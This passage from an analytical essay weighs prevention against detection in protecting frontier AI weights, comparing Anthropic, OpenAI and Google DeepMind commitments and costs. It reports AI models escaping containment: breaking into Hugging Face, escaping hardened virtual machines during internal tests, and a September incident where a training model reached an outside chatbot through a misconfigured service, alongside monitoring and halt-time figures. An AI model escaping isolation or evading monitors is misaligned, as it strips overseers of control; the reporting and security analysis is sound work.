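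This gives early spending on slow kinds of prevention an option value, because the developer can then get strong protection soon after deciding that it is necessary. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a secure facility costs $3 billion and takes three years to build. There is a 40% chance that in three years the developer's models will attract top-priority state operations. If they do, each year without the facility from then on brings an expected loss of $2 billion. The developer could spend $300 million now on the site, designs and chip features, which would cut the remaining work to six months and $2.7 billion.

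| Policy | Cost now | Further cost if the threat arrives | Average total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build everything now | $3 billion | $0 | $3 billion |
| Wait and see | $0 | $9 billion | $3.6 billion |
| Prepare now, finish if necessary | $0.3 billion | $3.7 billion | $1.8 billion |

Preparing is the cheapest policy when the chance of the threat is between about 6% and 73%. This argument for preparing barely applies to monitoring software. If software that takes a month to install would halve the expected loss, waiting until the threat arrives costs only about $33 million on average.

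*The Security Level 5 Taskforce* describes the SL5 Task Force's mission as preparing American developers to activate SL5 within three to six months of choosing to. The draft standard is meant to make this possible by 2028 or 2029.

SL5 may arrive too late. The draft is mainly meant for a developer close to fully automating AI research, and it quotes a January 2026 estimate by Anthropic's chief executive that this could be one to two years away. The Task Force thinks that on the default path, SL5 will probably arrive after automated research.

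Preparation also helps only if the developer knows when to complete it. A developer may never see evidence of theft by a state, so it needs a trigger it can observe, such as its own models' ability to do AI research.

Some kinds of detection also have to start early, so the argument doesn't always favour prevention. A developer can't go back and get access logs it didn't keep. Sensors that detect tampering inside a chip have to be part of the original design. The test for leaks in a model's answers needs a baseline from a time when the servers were uncompromised. Logs are the most attractive of these because they cost little.

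### What Anthropic commits to

Anthropic protects its models under a set of rules called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), which it activated in 2025. It describes more than 100 security controls that combine prevention and detection, aimed mainly at sophisticated non-state attackers. Two people have to authorise access to the weights, and staff computers run only approved software. Anthropic also introduced "preliminary" limits on how fast data can leave the systems that store the weights.

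Anthropic has adopted a form of the bandwidth cap, but to defend against a weaker attacker than the SL5 draft assumes. A cap on a network that serves customers has to let the model's answers through, and Anthropic doesn't claim that its cap would stop a leading state.

According to thezvi's commentary *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, version 3 of Anthropic's safety policy, from 2026, keeps the ASL-3 measures in force and requires protection against insiders. The policy's recommendations for the whole industry go further, covering threats from chief executives and naming RAND's SL4.

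Anthropic's review of recorded activity still didn't cover all employees or all use of sensitive computing clusters in August 2026, according to ai.rud.is (2026), a commentary on the company's risk report. This gap in detection matters most for insiders, who don't have to get past the preventive controls that block outsiders.

### What OpenAI commits to

OpenAI rebuilt much of its research infrastructure after its models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out how the company protects a model from training to release. The balance between isolation and monitoring changes along the way, as 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, explains:

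- Research: training runs without internet access, behind three layers of isolation, and OpenAI monitors everything its frontier models produce.
- Internal use: employees use the model for real work, so it can reach the internet, the company's source code and its internal messages. OpenAI relies more on monitoring and on the model's good behaviour.
- Public release: OpenAI adds outside testing and investigates suspicious users afterwards.

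OpenAI tests the isolation by having its own strongest models attack it. According to OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, the findings included escapes from hardened virtual machines and new paths to the internet. These tests provide feedback that real thefts may not, but only about attacks that OpenAI's models can devise. The company concedes that no amount of isolation is guaranteed to contain a more capable model, as 凤凰网's *OpenAI自曝模型突破网络限制，最强AI停训11天并升级安全防护* (2026) reports.

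An escape on September 20 shows why OpenAI also worked on its response to alerts. A model in training used a misconfigured network service to send questions to an outside chatbot. *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026) reports that OpenAI's monitors noticed within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but the agent ran for 2.5 hours. In August, OpenAI had told staff to pause an activity after a top-priority alert unless they could show within 30 minutes that the alert was false.

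OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a newer central system that stops a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. That doesn't include the time it takes to notice a problem or decide what to do. The output also stops if the system itself fails.

Suppose data is leaving at 1,000 GB a day and the thief needs 62.5 GB, the size of a 1 TB model after 16-fold compression.

| Response | Time from start to halt | Share of the model copied |
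|---|---|---|
| As in September | 2.5 hours | All of it |
| Alarm after 15 minutes, 30 minutes to decide, 35 seconds to halt | 46 minutes | 51% |
| Alarm after 15 minutes, then an automatic halt | 16 minutes | 17% |

Most of the gain comes from not waiting for a person to decide whether to act. OpenAI now halts a job automatically if its monitors detect that a model has reached the internet.

These measures would help less against a human thief, because OpenAI designed them to contain its own models. Stopping a model's output doesn't prevent a thief from copying the model file. Offline training makes theft harder, but less so once the model leaves the research stage. In its announcements about these measures, OpenAI doesn't rate its defences against outside attackers on RAND's scale or any other.

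### What Google DeepMind commits to

Sella Nevo, the first author of RAND's 2024 report, compared developers' public commitments in 2025. Nevo, in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, notes that Google DeepMind planned only SL2 for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties. That level protects against professional opportunists, but not against crime syndicates or insiders. (Nevo was harsher on OpenAI, which at the time had committed to no concrete security measures even for models that significantly raised the risk of biological or chemical terror.)

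Google DeepMind's actual defences may be better than its commitment, which is only a minimum. But none of the three companies claims in writing that it can withstand a top-priority operation by a leading state. This is roughly what the economics predicts for companies that bear only part of the harm from a theft.

### What they spend

None of the three companies appears to publish how much it spends on protecting its weights or how it divides that money between prevention and detection. The closest available figure for detection is in OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), which puts the computing power needed to monitor its models at roughly 20% of what those models use to produce their output. If the monitoring and the models share a fixed supply of computing power, the models can do about 17% less work. This figure covers watching models for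 misbehaviour, and watching for human intruders may take much less computing power.

Nevo estimates that full-scale SL5 data centres would cost tens of billions of dollars, and proposes that the government own them. The earlier class I formula wouldn't justify spending that much on security alone, since it justified only $874 million even for a combined loss of $100 billion. But the estimate covers entire data centres, which developers need anyway, and Nevo doesn't separate out the cost of security. If an ordinary site cost $20 billion and security added a tenth, prevention would cost $2 billion.

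Without better figures, nobody outside these companies can check whether their budgets match any of the models.

### How AI changes both prices

AI should make some kinds of prevention cheaper. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* says AI helps defenders find and fix flaws on a scale that was previously impossible. The gain could be largest in formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a program has a certain property. Such a proof rules out a whole class of flaws, so defenders don't have to search for them one at a time. The work is very slow by hand, and verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took about 20 person-years. Nevo wants a government research programme on formal verification for frontier AI systems.

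A proof still holds as attackers improve, provided that nobody changes the code. It therefore resembles the one-off prevention that Nagaraj and Lee favour over detectors that need constant updates. But it covers only the property someone chose to prove, such as the absence of memory errors on inputs up to a certain size. It doesn't stop a thief with a stolen password. A large AI company's software can run to billions of lines, according to Nevo, which is far too much to verify soon. The minimal software inside a weight enclave would be a much more realistic target.

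Anthropic found that AI lets attackers work faster and against more targets with fewer resources. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes a model that, with the right tools, can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. A thief with such a model wouldn't need to stockpile zero-days. OpenAI calls the present a "defender's window" in which AI gives defenders an advantage that may not last.

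Ebel and Mitra's model illustrates how these changes interact. In the earlier example, a state valued the weights at $10 billion and paid $10 million per attempt. The table shows the cost of deterring that state if AI made attempts ten times cheaper, and then if AI also halved the price of defence.

| Situation | Class I | Class II |
|---|---|---|
| Original example | $8 billion | $131 million |
| Attempts cost a tenth as much | $80 billion | $181 million |
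| Defence also costs half as much | $40 billion | $91 million |

The two changes together make deterrence five times as expensive under one formula and about 30% cheaper under the other. So which side gains from AI depends on how quickly spending reduces the risk, a quantity that was already close to a guess.

Faster attacks also make spending on detection less effective, because a thief who can find the weights in an hour instead of a week leaves fewer traces and gives defenders less time to respond. But AI systems can also read every alert, which would have helped the defenders in SILENTSHIELD. OpenAI expects models to do most of its security work soon.

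AI could also undermine the encryption that protects copies of the weights as they move between sites, for example by finding a mathematical weakness in a widely used algorithm.

A spy could then record the traffic on a cable outside the developer's buildings and decrypt it later, without entering the developer's systems. The developer would almost never detect such a theft, so only prevention would help.

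The SL5 draft requires two encryption devices from different suppliers on every link between sites. This protects against a mistake by one supplier, but not against a weakness in an algorithm that both devices use. The draft's other precautions would still work if such a weakness were found, including alarmed cable conduits and the rule that large transfers from an enclave travel on guarded physical media. However, a thief who stole those media and could break their encryption would be able to read the data.

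### The cost in research speed

The main objection to heavy prevention is that it slows research. OpenAI reported in August 2026 that its new security requirements had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". It paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks and held back its largest planned run. After the September escape, it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for another 11 days.

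The stricter SL5 rules would stop researchers from experimenting freely on machines that hold the weights, and might make it impossible to train one model across several sites. The resulting delay could easily cost more than the security equipment. If the rules slowed a developer's work by 10%, the developer would lose about 1.2 months of progress a year. At an invented value of $500 million a month, that is $600 million, more than twice the best total budget for a $10 billion loss in the earlier class I example.

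Nevo replies that the country could prepare in advance and switch on the strict rules only when a model became important enough. Designing secure chips and testing a small secure site doesn't by itself slow anyone's research. OpenAI's experience partly supports this, because it had to rebuild its isolation in a hurry after an incident, with training paused, which is an expensive time to do it. But once the rules are in force, researchers still have to work under them.

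Speed is also worth less if a rival can steal the result. Suppose a developer is six months ahead of a rival state, and a year of strict rules would shorten that lead by 1.2 months. A theft would eliminate the lead. If the rules prevented theft entirely, the developer's expected lead would be longer with them than without them whenever the chance of theft without them was above 20%.

That calculation is about a foreign state, but a developer may worry more about a domestic competitor. Strict security rules don't slow a competitor that ignores them. Nevo argues that this is why companies in a close race underinvest in security, and that a developer acting alone puts itself at a disadvantage. A requirement on every American developer would remove that disadvantage against domestic competitors, but not against foreign ones, which wouldn't have to follow it.
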